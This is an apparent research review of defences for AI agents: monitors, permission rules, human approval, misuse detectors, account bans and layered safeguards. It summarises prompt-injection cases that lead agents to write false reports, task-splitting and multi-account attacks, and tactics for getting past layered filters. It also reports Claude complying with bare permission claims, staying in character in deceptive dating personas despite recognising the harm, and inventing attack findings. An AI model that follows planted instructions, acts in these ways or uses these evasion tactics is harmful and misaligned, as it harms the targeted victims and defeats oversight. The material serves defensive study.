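The researchers compared four monitors with several learned defences. The strongest learned defence marks outside text in the prompt and has the same model check that text for attacks. The researchers counted how many of the 33 attack variants each monitor would let through. They also ran the tasks with two small open-weight models, the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and simulated an adaptive attacker with up to 25 tries per campaign.

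| Defence | Variants let through, of 33 | Successful attack episodes, smaller model | Successful attack episodes, larger model | Successful campaigns, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66% | 86% | 100% |
| Tool allow-list | 27 | 42% | 67% | 85% |
| Simple argument checks | 18 | 10% | 21% | 85% |
| Careful argument checks | 6 | 9% | 22% | 31% |
| Task permissions and a flow rule | 1 | 1.3% | 7.7% | 8% |
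| Marked text and a detector | – | 10% | 0% | 100% |

Each figure for the real models comes from 156 attack episodes. The models were easy to fool. Behind the strictest monitor, they proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of episodes, but the monitor blocked nearly all of those actions. It also blocked the smaller model's own mistakes. With no defence, that model took unauthorised actions in 40% of harmless episodes and completed only 50% of the tasks, compared with 71% with the strictest monitor.

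Simple and careful argument checks did about equally well in the tests with real models, because the attacks in those tests didn't vary the form of the arguments. The simulated attacker did vary it, and beat the simple checks in 85% of campaigns and the careful ones in 31%. A company that tests its monitor only with fixed attacks could therefore miss a careless check, such as one that lets a stranger onto a list of recipients.

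The simulated attacker beat every learned defence in every campaign, but the researchers had assumed that these defences weaken with each try. Their real-model data contradict this. Aljumaily and colleagues used the measured rates to estimate that an attacker with ten independent tries would beat the combination of marked text and a detector 38% of the time on the smaller model and never on the larger one. This combination also did better than the strictest monitor in the single-try test on the larger model. However, nobody optimised those attacks against the detector. The attacks by Nasr and colleagues on 12 published defences are better evidence of how defences perform against optimised attacks.

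### The right action with the wrong content

In the tests with real models, all 14 attacks that got past the strictest monitor involved the same task. The user wanted a report on equipment pressure, and the planted instructions made the agent write a false one. The larger model wrote the false report in all 12 attack episodes for this task. The monitor allowed the false reports because the user had authorised a report and the agent wrote it to the right place.

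The same thing could happen in the office if a planted instruction makes the assistant write that a supplier has changed its bank account. The assistant sends this summary to the right colleague. The query and the email are both part of the user's task. The theft happens later, when the colleague pays the next invoice. *Are You Sure?* (2026) suggests the colleague may not notice because people ask whether an unexpected email is safe, but tend to ask only whether an assistant has finished the job they gave it.

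In the simulation, a fully compromised model got past the strictest monitor in 23% of episodes but never carried out a severe action. The average harm was 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 10. That figure may understate the danger, because Aljumaily and colleagues rated severity by tool, not by content. A false report about the pressure in a pipe scores 3, the same as a false report about something trivial.

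The strictest monitor also had an unrealistic advantage because its permissions matched the test's own definition of what the user had authorised, which made its rules almost complete by design. When the researchers simulated gaps by including each rule with 80% probability, average harm rose from 0.69 to 1.62. At 60%, it rose to 3.21.

### Rules that a language model writes

Progent and similar systems use a language model to draft the permissions for each request. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that systems turning plain language into policies typically don't check the result.

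Cardei and colleagues measured the effect with CoDA, their system that enforces a policy while a diffusion model generates text. They tested two sets of policies with the same enforcement software. People produced the ideal policies by revising a model's drafts over several rounds, partly using test results, while a language model wrote the automatic policies in one go. An adaptive attacker had up to 100 tries at each scenario in AgentDojo, the test environment for hijacking.

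No attack succeeded under the ideal policies. With the main diffusion model, the attacker breached about 10% of the banking scenarios under the automatic policies, but none of the Slack, travel or office scenarios.

| Source of the banking policy | Scenarios breached | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 77.8% | 54.2% |
| Ideal policy | 0.0% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.0% | 50.7% |
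| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.8% | 54.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 52.1% |

Fixed attacks had succeeded less than 2% of the time under the same automatic banking policies. The attacker needed repeated tries to find gaps in the rules. The agent completed fewer tasks under the ideal policies, so part of their protection probably came from being stricter.

The models that wrote the policies were given only the user's request, descriptions of the tools and a list of the available checks, so no planted text could have misled them. The rules they wrote were too loose. The design of the checks may have contributed. In banking, the check on arguments switches off if the request doesn't contain a permitted value. In the office setting, a request to send a summary "to whoever asked for it" contains no address, so a check of this kind would let the assistant send the summary to anyone. In the travel and office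 settings, CoDA instead withheld such actions until it had a permitted value, and no attack succeeded there. The design of the check isn't a complete explanation, because the ideal banking policies worked with the same check.

*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) found more basic errors. When a model wrote formal access policies in a single step, 62.5% of those that should have denied access were wrong. Some passed the automatic format checks but prohibited nothing. The model also omitted the ownership condition from 60% of the policies that depended on one. If the office let account managers export only their own customers' records, this mistake would let them export everyone's.

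A model can also misapply a correct rule. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan had a model sort tools by what they do, such as spending money or deleting something, so that a user could ban a whole category. The model's mistakes would have let through 14% of the tools that a ban should have stopped. Yan used ordinary tool descriptions, so an attacker who wrote misleading ones might get more tools past the ban.

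A hard rule written by a model contains any mistakes the model made, and ordinary code then enforces them reliably. If the model also updates the rules after reading outside text, an attacker may be able to influence them too, so Progent requires approval for any change that would allow a new action. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) found in a small independent test of this approach that the success rate of an adaptive attack stayed low, at 2.6%. A model can therefore help write rules safely if something else limits what its mistakes can allow.

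### How often people approve harmful actions

When no rule settles a case, many systems ask the user. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. Better evidence comes from the company's experiment with planted dangerous commands, in which testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, though, and might have been more careful with their own files at risk.

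People also avoid the prompts. Almost half of the active users of the agent's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review had contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it studied on agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt had shown a command without explaining its effect on the files.

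*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send an outside auditor a report with only the totals from some invoices. A planted note makes the agent copy the full invoices into the report. The agent then asks for permission to send the report to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the recipient is correct.

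The researchers showed requests of this kind, along with harmless ones, to 80 volunteers. With an ordinary prompt, the volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests. When the prompt included the user's original restriction and a full log of the agent's actions, they approved 32.5%. When it also stated the combined effect of the earlier steps and the pending action, they approved 24.2%, though the difference between 32.5% and 24.2% could be due to chance. The most detailed prompt raised the median decision time from 16 to 33 seconds.

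Letting users set rules in advance may not help. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who decided on every action approved the excessive ones 40% of the time. Another group first wrote their own rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" 81% of the time, and then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Fatigue is unlikely to explain the higher rate, since they saw fewer prompts than the first group. Some of the excessive actions were mild, such as buying $12 travel insurance, so a person might reasonably have welcomed them.

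Over longer periods, people who review agents' work seem to become more lenient. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last, while their comments per review fell by 22%. The drop in comments suggests that the reviewers were checking less, but they could also have been right to approve more, because the agents may have improved during the study.

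### Repeated requests for approval

A hijacked agent can ask again after a refusal. If a reviewer has an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving each harmful request, the chance that at least one gets through is 19% with two requests and 88% with 20. A fixed limit, after which the system refuses automatically, keeps the number of tries small.

Aljumaily and colleagues simulated such a limit, with reviewers who become less careful as requests pile up. With no monitor and no limit, a fully compromised model got at least one severe action past the reviewer in every episode. A limit of two requests cut this to 37% of episodes, and a limit of one to 17%. But the simulated reviewer starts out catching 90% of harmful requests, whereas Anthropic's real testers caught 13.6%. At that rate, the first harmful request would get through 86% of the time, so limiting later ones would make little difference.

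The software that handles approvals also has gaps. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill found that none of the seven agent runtimes they could test limited repeated requests. They also found that in four of eight runtimes, the action that ran could differ from the one approved.

In the simulation, having a person review the most severe actions added nothing to the strictest monitor, which had already blocked them. Review helped more when it covered permitted actions that the agent took after reading outside data, cutting a fully compromised model's success rate from 23% to 9% of episodes. The false summary is one such action, but to catch it, the reviewer would have to compare it with the original emails, which could take as long as writing the summary by hand.

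### Harmless agents that look like intruders

Detection rules also depend on human attention, and coding agents now set off rules that security companies wrote to catch intruders. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (July 2026) reported on seven days of June data from Windows computers. Counted by the number of computers affected, 56% of the blocks involved access to stored passwords and other credentials, and 29% involved running suspicious commands or programs.

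OpenAI's Codex was trying to install Python from its official website when a rule blocked the first download tool it used. It tried several variations and then switched to another tool, which a second rule blocked. Intruders use both tools and also switch methods when something fails. In another case, an agent automating a web browser decrypted the browser's saved credentials. Sophos thought this was almost certainly harmless but that blocking it was right, because password thieves do the same thing.

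The percentages show what kinds of rules the agents triggered, not how often harmless work triggered one. Sophos didn't say how many computers or how much agent activity the percentages cover, so readers can't calculate a false-positive rate from the data. It described the analysis as a first look at a short period and called the change "not large yet".

False alarms encourage people to make exceptions to hard rules. If the office exempts its assistant from a rule about stored passwords, an attacker who plants an instruction can use the same exemption to steal the passwords. The office could limit the exemption to one program and one task, but someone would have to update it whenever the assistant's work changed.

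### When the user is the fraudster

Hard rules offer the least protection in case B, where a fraudster asks the assistant to write and send deceptive emails. The fraudster is an employee who is allowed to use the email tool, and the recipients are customers the office normally writes to. A false notice that the company's bank details have changed therefore passes the same checks as a true one. Even the strictest monitor that Aljumaily and colleagues tested would allow the false notice, because it takes its permissions from the user's request.

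An employer could set tighter limits. It could let the assistant send only fixed templates, but then the assistant couldn't answer most letters. It could cap the number of emails per hour, but an attacker may need only one false notice to steal a large payment. It could require a second employee to approve every message to a customer, but that would bring back the problems of human review.

Whether an email is deceptive depends on whether its claims are true, and a rule can check claims only against facts that someone has put into machine-readable form. For example, a rule could compare every account number in outgoing emails with the company's records and block any email with a number that doesn't match. That would stop the false bank notice, but the fraudster could ask for an email with a different lie.

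## Can misuse be detected when the work is split into harmless-looking parts?

Dividing harmful work into parts that each look harmless is called task splitting, or a decomposition attack. The fraudster in case B could do this without ever requesting a deceptive email, by asking the office assistant for four things on four different days: a list of customers with large unpaid invoices, the office's last notice about its payment details, a new version of that notice with a blank for the account number, and an email to each customer with the notice attached, after the fraudster has filled in the number by hand. Honest employees make requests like these all the time.

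A more accurate judge of single requests wouldn't solve this, because the harm comes from the combination. Suppose 10% of honest employees make each of the four requests in a given month, independently of the others. Any one request is weak evidence of fraud, but only $0.1^4$, or one in 10,000, honest employees would make all four. A judge given the whole month's requests therefore has much better evidence than one given a single day's. This still isn't proof, because the requests aren't independent in practice. When the office does change its bank, the clerk who tells the customers has good reason to make all four.

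### Splitting work between models

An attacker can also choose which model does which part. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) gave the difficult but harmless parts of a task to a strong, well-guarded model and the easy but harmful parts to a weaker model that didn't refuse. Together, the two models produced hacking scripts, vulnerable code and manipulative tweets at much higher rates than either did alone, even though the strong model never had to produce anything harmful. In case B, a downloaded model with its refusals removed could write the lie, while the office's assistant supplied the customer list and the company's usual wording.

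Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured how much splitting a task helps attackers answer hard questions in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. From 4,800 generated candidates, they kept 50 multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models refused and weak models usually got wrong. A weak model then broke each question into parts, sent them to a strong model and combined the answers. Asked directly, GPT-5 gave the right answer 1.3% of the time, mostly because it refused. The best of four jailbreaks raised this to 18.7%, and the best form of task splitting raised it to 50.6%. The weak model alone scored close to random guessing, which is a fairer baseline than 1.3% because an attacker can always guess. Splitting helped most against the models that refused most. Against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an ordinary jailbreak worked just as well.

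### What real attackers have done

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group had built a program that kept track of the whole attack and gave Claude small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences.

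Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude exaggerated findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its claims.

Anthropic eventually detected the campaign from its sustained activity, which peaked at several requests per second, faster than any person could work by hand. It spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. Judging each job separately had failed to expose the campaign, and the pattern of activity exposed it only after the group had broken into some of its targets.

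In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) looked for what sets the most dangerous attackers apart among 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The espionage group scored 100, the maximum, on Anthropic's own risk scale, but it used 30 known attack techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. Across all the accounts, the number of techniques was only weakly related to risk. The group stood out because its program chained the steps together with little human help. Anthropic is therefore developing detectors for long autonomous runs as well as for particular techniques. The study covers only accounts that Anthropic caught, so it can't show whether attackers who escape notice behave the same way.

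Criminals with fewer resources have used simpler versions of the same methods. In August 2026 Cisco's threat research group, Talos, published an analysis of prompt logs that attackers had left on computers. Talos found no sophisticated evasion, such as encoded requests. Attackers most often just claimed to have permission, and the model complied without checking. Some saved the claim in the agent's memory so that it applied to every later session.

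Other attackers split risky work across sessions and files. The most elaborate example was Hephaestus, a toolkit that divided an intrusion among more than a dozen specialised agents. No agent was given the full objective, and their instructions were neutrally worded. Its operators broke into a series of organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no sign that the models had objected.

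When models did refuse, their refusals often made little difference. One model increasingly resisted as it became clear that its user was building a tool to flood other people's systems with traffic, but it had already written the basic tool by then. Task splitting makes late refusals likely because the purpose may become clear only after the model has delivered most of the parts. Another attacker ran into refusals while looking for flaws in apps on the messaging service Telegram, then switched to an uncensored model that did the work.

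Talos concluded that the models' safeguards gave little protection. The logs support this for attackers who persisted, but attackers who gave up after one refusal would have left little evidence. More careful attackers are probably missing from the evidence too, because they would have deleted their logs.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The case most like case B involved a studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps. In two weeks, Claude ran over 4,700 fake personas that talked to at least 25,000 people. These people had been told that everyone on the apps was human, and they had to pay to keep messaging. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing service, and no single exchange revealed the deception or the payments. In a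 few sampled exchanges, Claude's reasoning showed that it recognised the harm, but it stayed in character.

### Why Fable and Mythos are almost absent

Only one misuse case in the September report involved Claude Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most strongly guarded models, and it was a case of distillation, the large-scale copying of a model's abilities. Two other cases suggest the safeguards had some effect. The Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills but gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals used only the older Sonnet 4 and the small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic attributes this to the classifiers on its stronger models.

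But attackers also had little time to use Fable. The public had access for only a little over two of the nine months, because Fable launched in June and was then suspended. Mythos was never open to the public. Many of the operations began before Fable existed, and older models were good enough for them.

The report also includes only misuse that Anthropic found. A well-split task could go unnoticed on any model. The self-assessment check that Anthropic introduced in June soon uncovered large-scale misuse that its other methods had missed. Anthropic chose cases that were notable or new, so they can't be used to compare misuse rates between models. An attacker who gave up on Fable and finished the job with Opus would appear as an Opus case, even though the harm was the same.

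### Detectors that follow the whole sequence

The obvious response to task splitting is to have the detector check each prompt together with earlier ones. Brown and colleagues first tested a detector, Meta's Llama Guard 3, on single prompts. Its AUC, which would be 0.5 for guessing, was 0.71 for jailbreaks but only 0.60 for the parts of split tasks. Training the detector on the same kinds of attack raised its AUC to 0.89 for jailbreaks and 0.76 for the parts of split tasks.

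They then stored each user's 30 most suspicious prompts, out of as many as 400, and had a model judge them together. With the larger of two judges, the AUC for telling harmful users from harmless ones rose from 0.71 to 0.86. Keeping the most suspicious prompts works better than keeping the latest ones, because an attacker can't push the harmful prompts out of memory by sending harmless ones. But attackers who mixed in many harmless prompts still caused a lot more false alarms.

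In 2025, Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed a monitor for agents that rereads the conversation so far after each new message. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested that monitor's prompts against several alternatives. The test used 582 harmful tasks, each split into 3 to 13 requests, and 583 harmless counterparts. One language model played the agent and simulated its tools. The paper also tested the monitors on hijacking. Each monitor was allowed to flag up to 10% of the harmless records.

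| What the monitor judges | Split tasks flagged | Split tasks flagged at the right time | Hijackings flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% |
| Whole conversation, using a 2025 prompt | 94.4% | 13.6% | Too many false alarms |
| Whole conversation, for harmful intent | 95.6% | 16.6% | Too many false alarms |
| The agent's latest action, with the whole conversation as context | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% |
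| Quotes that another model picks from the conversation | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% |

Giving the monitor the whole conversation helped, but the monitor given only one message still caught 78.4% of the split tasks. This suggests that many of them contained a step that looked harmful by itself, such as sending a phishing email several requests before the final goal. A fraudster as careful as the one in case B would be harder to catch.

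A flag was well timed if it came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the goal. Most badly timed flags came too early, often during harmless preparation. In the hijacking test, monitors that looked for harmful intent also flagged harmless records, because they reacted to planted instructions even when the agent had ignored them. Monitors that judged the agent's actions largely avoided this problem. However, with most of the models tested, they still flagged 28% to 48% of the records in which the agent refused at the first harmful step of a split task.

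A limit of 10% false alarms is also very loose. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers refuse about 0.05% of real traffic, and a provider with millions of users couldn't investigate a tenth of its harmless conversations. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors under adversarial pressure only in an exploratory study. They warn that a good score on their benchmark doesn't show that a monitor would withstand a deliberate attacker or that it is ready to control real traffic.

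Another approach takes much less computation and borrows from banks, which look for patterns across payments. In *A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) calculated 42 features of an agent's session. These include whether an email recipient is new, how many of the last three turns used a high-risk tool, and how soon the agent sent something outside after reading a sensitive file. A small model based on decision trees uses the features to score the session before each tool call.

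The researchers generated 12,000 artificial conversations from templates and kept 2,400 for testing, half of them attacks. Their detector stopped 92% of the attacks. A text classifier that read the last three turns stopped 77%, and one that read only the current turn stopped 15%. A simple keyword rule stopped 68%. Their detector took 4.6 milliseconds per check, compared with about 43 for the text classifiers.

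These results probably overstate the detector's accuracy, because the same researchers designed both the features and the four attack patterns. About 10% of its alarms were false, even though half the conversations were attacks. If harmful and harmless moments were equally common in the test, the detector wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless ones. At that rate, nearly all its alarms would be false in real use, where misuse is rare. The attacks also ended in an event that a hard rule could detect, such as sending out a sensitive file. Case B has no such event, because emailing customers is part of the assistant's job.

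### Linking sessions and accounts

A detector that stores past requests still has to identify which ones belong together. An account name is the simplest link, but providers can also compare payment cards, network addresses and the timing of requests. Clustering compares the requests themselves. The provider converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups similar requests from different accounts, and has a model or a person examine suspicious groups.

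Investigators can also link accounts by their users' habits. Anthropic found propaganda operations that reused the same instruction files almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. In another case, shared hosting helped it trace about 70 supposedly independent news sites to one advertising agency.

Sometimes the work is split across several companies, and no single one can see enough of it. The dating-app studio used Claude for the conversations and other companies' models for images and suggested replies. Anthropic shared its findings with those companies and gave Apple and Google technical details that could help them find the apps. Companies can share indicators such as web domains and network addresses without handing over customers' conversations, but attackers can replace these indicators fairly easily. Attackers' working habits are harder to change, but detecting them usually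 requires examining more of what customers write.

This takes some privacy from honest users, because the provider has to keep and compare everyone's requests to find the few that belong to an attack. Anthropic already requires customers to let it keep Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days. Exempting customers with sensitive data would leave a gap in detection. In one of the September cases, a platform serving virologists sent its requests through a service that kept no data, so investigators could not see what the requests contained.

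Requests from one account can also come from several people. Anthropic found one account relaying requests for more than a dozen unrelated customers. A politically motivated hacker ran a month-long campaign using stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a customer's account, so the attacks were mixed in with the owners' normal traffic. In cases like these, a monitor with per-account memory may attribute an attack to an honest customer or fail to link the accounts an attacker uses.

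Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, studied attackers who can send each part of a task from a separate account that the provider can't link to the others. They built 91 harmful programming tasks that needed 365 parts, or about four each, and collected harmless requests for the same parts. To stop a task, the provider has to block at least one of its parts. If the provider can't tell the attacker's requests from harmless ones, blocking one part in four also blocks about a quarter of the harmless requests.

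Suppose there is one matching honest request for each part. Let $\beta$ be the share of these honest requests that the provider blocks, and let $d=91/365\approx0.25$. If the attacker tries each part once, even an ideal defence can't push the attack success rate per task below

$$1-\frac{\beta}{d}.$$

Blocking 1% of the honest requests therefore still lets the attacker complete 96% of the tasks. If everyone can try each part up to $R$ times, the limit becomes

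$$1-\frac{\beta}{d\,\big(R-(R-1)\beta\big)},$$

which is about 99% for five tries. In experiments with 11,393 matching honest requests, Sun and colleagues tested ten defences, including one that knew exactly which part each request supplied. None stopped the attacks while blocking at most 1% of the matching requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones.

The result depends on attackers having plenty of new accounts that look like honest users' accounts. If honest users make the same requests repeatedly from established accounts, while attackers use new ones, the provider can block sensitive requests from new accounts and inconvenience few people. How well detection works therefore depends heavily on how hard it is to get a convincing account.

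### Identity checks, limits and vetted access

Hard rules that don't depend on understanding any request can make accounts harder to get and less useful to attackers. Providers can check customers' identities, cap how much each account may use a model, and reserve the strongest models for approved customers.

Per-account caps work poorly against someone with thousands of accounts. According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI company Moonshot sent almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged fewer than six requests a day, which no reasonable cap would stop. Alibaba's distillation campaign was easier to limit. It peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or up to about 860 each. To keep up that volume under a daily cap of 100, Alibaba would have needed almost 30,000 accounts, which would have cost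 more and created more chances of being caught.

Identity checks make new accounts harder to get. Anthropic can require one when it sees signs of abuse, such as someone reselling access, and it bans accounts that fail. But one criminal group used automation to get past identity checks at financial exchanges and online marketplaces, and tricked real people into completing checks for it. Similar methods might also work against Anthropic's checks. Checks also shut out honest people who lack the right documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous.

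Users can return after their accounts are banned. After Anthropic banned the virologists' platform in May 2026, its operator returned within days and was using new identities within weeks. When the company banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

Under vetted access, nobody can use a model until the provider has approved them. Anthropic argues that this is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biology capabilities. It points to two research projects on venoms and toxins that its classifier mostly allowed, since the same work could lead to medicines or poisons. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) notes that Anthropic didn't claim the scientists in its biology cases meant any harm. Checking who they are and where they work would give a provider information that their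 requests don't contain, though the provider could still misjudge them.

Some evidence suggests that restricting access works. One criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. It tried more than a dozen routes, and Anthropic reports that all failed. But the group did steal other companies' API keys, and a key stolen from an approved customer could give a thief the same access as the customer.

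Vetting doesn't help much in case B, because the fraudster already works for the office and needs only ordinary abilities such as writing emails. Unlike the provider, the office knows which employee is behind each login, so it can connect requests made on different days. But it can't connect them to requests the employee makes on a private account.

Attackers can also take the blocked part of a task to another model. The virologists' platform automatically sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards, but the finished system ran on local models. The Next Web reported that banning the consultant's account didn't affect the system.

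## What is gained by combining the defences?

Companies often run several defences together, hoping that each will stop some attacks that the others miss. Engineers call this defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains it with the Swiss cheese model, in which every layer has holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up. The value of an extra layer therefore depends on how often it stops attacks that get through the others.

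### Do layers multiply?

If layer $i$ misses an attack with probability $m_i$ and the layers fail independently, the attack gets past all $k$ of them with probability

$$m_1 m_2\cdots m_k.$$

If three layers each miss 10% of attacks, and their misses are independent, together they let through 0.1%. If all three miss the same attacks, they let through 10%, no better than one layer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that people recommend layers without working out how much protection each adds, and that the product of the miss rates needs correcting wherever the misses are not independent.

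Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the correction for two layers that judge the same input. With $\rho$ for the correlation between their misses, the share of attacks that gets past both is

$$m_1m_2+\rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}.$$

If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and their misses have a correlation of 0.4, together they let through 4.6%. That is more than four times the 1% expected if their misses were independent, but less than half of what one layer lets through alone.

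Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the effect of combining defences on 1,119 proposed agent actions, including 560 that a defence should block. One layer was a set of 174 rules that match patterns in an action's text, and the others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair of layers | Each missed | Both would miss if independent | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
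| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Together, the rules and the judge had a miss rate close to the product of their separate miss rates, while the two judges made many of the same mistakes. Judges from different companies shared about as many mistakes as judges from the same company. A layer's accuracy on its own was also a poor guide to how much it added to the other layers. An extra pack of rules cut the rule layer's misses by 20% but caught no action that a group of three judges had missed.

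Yang's test detected no link between the failures of rules and judges, but that does not establish that they fail independently. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the defences, and the rules came from the same project as the test cases. The rules missed 52.9% of a set of cloud-computing actions they weren't written for. On another team's collection of risky commands, rules paired with a judge were about midway between failing independently and failing together.

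The results also depend on what happens when a layer passes the decision to a person. One judge referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a person. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those 47 count as caught and 9.8% if they don't, so the higher rate is the relevant one for a company with nobody to review them.

### Why layers fail together

Layers trained on the same data can learn the same shortcuts, and an email that fools the agent's model may also fool a judge built on that model. Using a different model for the judge helps against attacks copied from one model to another, which worked much less often on the second model in the benchmark by Jain and colleagues. It helps less with cases that any language model would find hard, which may be why Yang's judges made overlapping errors even when their models came from different companies.

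Safeguards can fail on the same requests simply because some requests are harder to block. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around a small, weakly protected open model and attacked each one separately. Leaving aside the strongest, the safeguards tended to fail on the same harmful requests. About 71% of that correlation disappeared once the researchers accounted for how readily the model answered each request without the safeguards.

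They then attacked the safeguards as a group. When the strongest, a guard classifier, was left out, 57.3% of attacks succeeded, although the separate tests had predicted 47.3%. The best of the remaining six had let through 64.7% by itself, so adding the other five lowered the rate by only 7.4 percentage points. With the guard classifier included, 2% succeeded, compared with 3% for that classifier alone. The full group also refused 83% of harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful ones, when the separate tests had predicted 60%. Some safeguards changed the text that others then processed, which caused refusals that none of them produced alone. The model is old, so the exact rates matter less than the direction of the errors. Testing the safeguards separately made the group look safer and less prone to refusing harmless prompts than it was.

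Multiplying the layers' miss rates can overstate the protection if an attacker can find out which layer blocked an attempt. Suppose three independent layers each miss 10% of attempts. An attacker who sees only that an attempt failed needs 1,000 tries on average. If the attacker learns which layer blocked it, and can change the part of the text that triggered that layer without affecting the others, beating them one at a time takes about 30 tries. A system can hide this information by giving the same refusal after the same delay whichever layer blocked the attempt, but honest users then get no hint about what to change.

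Combining defences can also increase false alarms. If any layer can block a request, three layers that each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests will together block about 3% if their errors are independent, and 1% if they all block the same ones. Layers that make different mistakes therefore catch more attacks but also block more harmless requests.

*Gandalf the Red* (2025) studied combined defences with a public game in which players try to get a model to reveal a password. The defences were a simple word filter, a model that checks each exchange, and stricter instructions in the prompt. In one comparison, only 14.5% of the attacks triggered all three. Among players who had already beaten each defence separately, 2.9% to 6.4% beat the three together, depending on the task the model was set. The best rule for combining them was often between blocking when any defence is triggered and blocking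 only when all are.

### What a ban changes

Layers can also work together over time, with one of them detecting failed attempts so that the provider can shut the attacker out. Suppose each try succeeds with probability $p$, and a failed try gets the account banned with probability $d$. A failure that goes unnoticed leaves the attacker where they started, so only successes and bans matter. The chance of success before a ban is

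$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)d}.$$

With $p=1\%$ and $d=50\%$, the attacker's chance of success is about 2% per account, so the attacker needs about 50 accounts on average. Bans don't change the average number of tries, which stays at 100, but they raise the cost. At ten cents a try, 100 tries cost $10. If each new account costs $20 in fees and forged documents, the accounts add about $1,000.

Banning people after one alarm would also shut out many honest users. If a detector wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests, and these false alarms are independent, about 63% of honest users who make 2,000 requests will trigger at least one alarm. About 8% will trigger three or more. Waiting for the third alarm therefore spares most of these honest users, but it also raises the attacker's chance per account to nearly 6%, so about 17 accounts are enough. In practice, false alarms cluster in certain jobs, so a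 virologist would trigger many more than these averages suggest.

In *Gandalf the Red*, ending a session after three alarms would have stopped 75% of the attacks that all the filters had missed. The researchers calculated this from recorded games in which players lost nothing by triggering an alarm. Attackers who knew about the limit would probably be more careful.

Bans are awkward to test together with other safeguards, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for weaknesses. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes letting testers continue and adding a time penalty whenever the system would have banned them. The size of the penalty is based on a separate team's measurement of how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.

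The formula assumes that the provider sees every try and that new accounts are hard to get. Moonshot's 5,380 fraudulent accounts show that new accounts can be easy to get. Bans also do little in case A, where a supplier's email contains an instruction for the office assistant to send out the customer list. Banning the account where the attack appeared would punish the victim. The sender has no account to lose, can practise on a rented copy of the model, and can get a new email address almost for free.

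### Adding a detector to a strict monitor

Aljumaily and colleagues also simulated their strictest monitor together with their strongest learned defence, which combines marked text with a detector.

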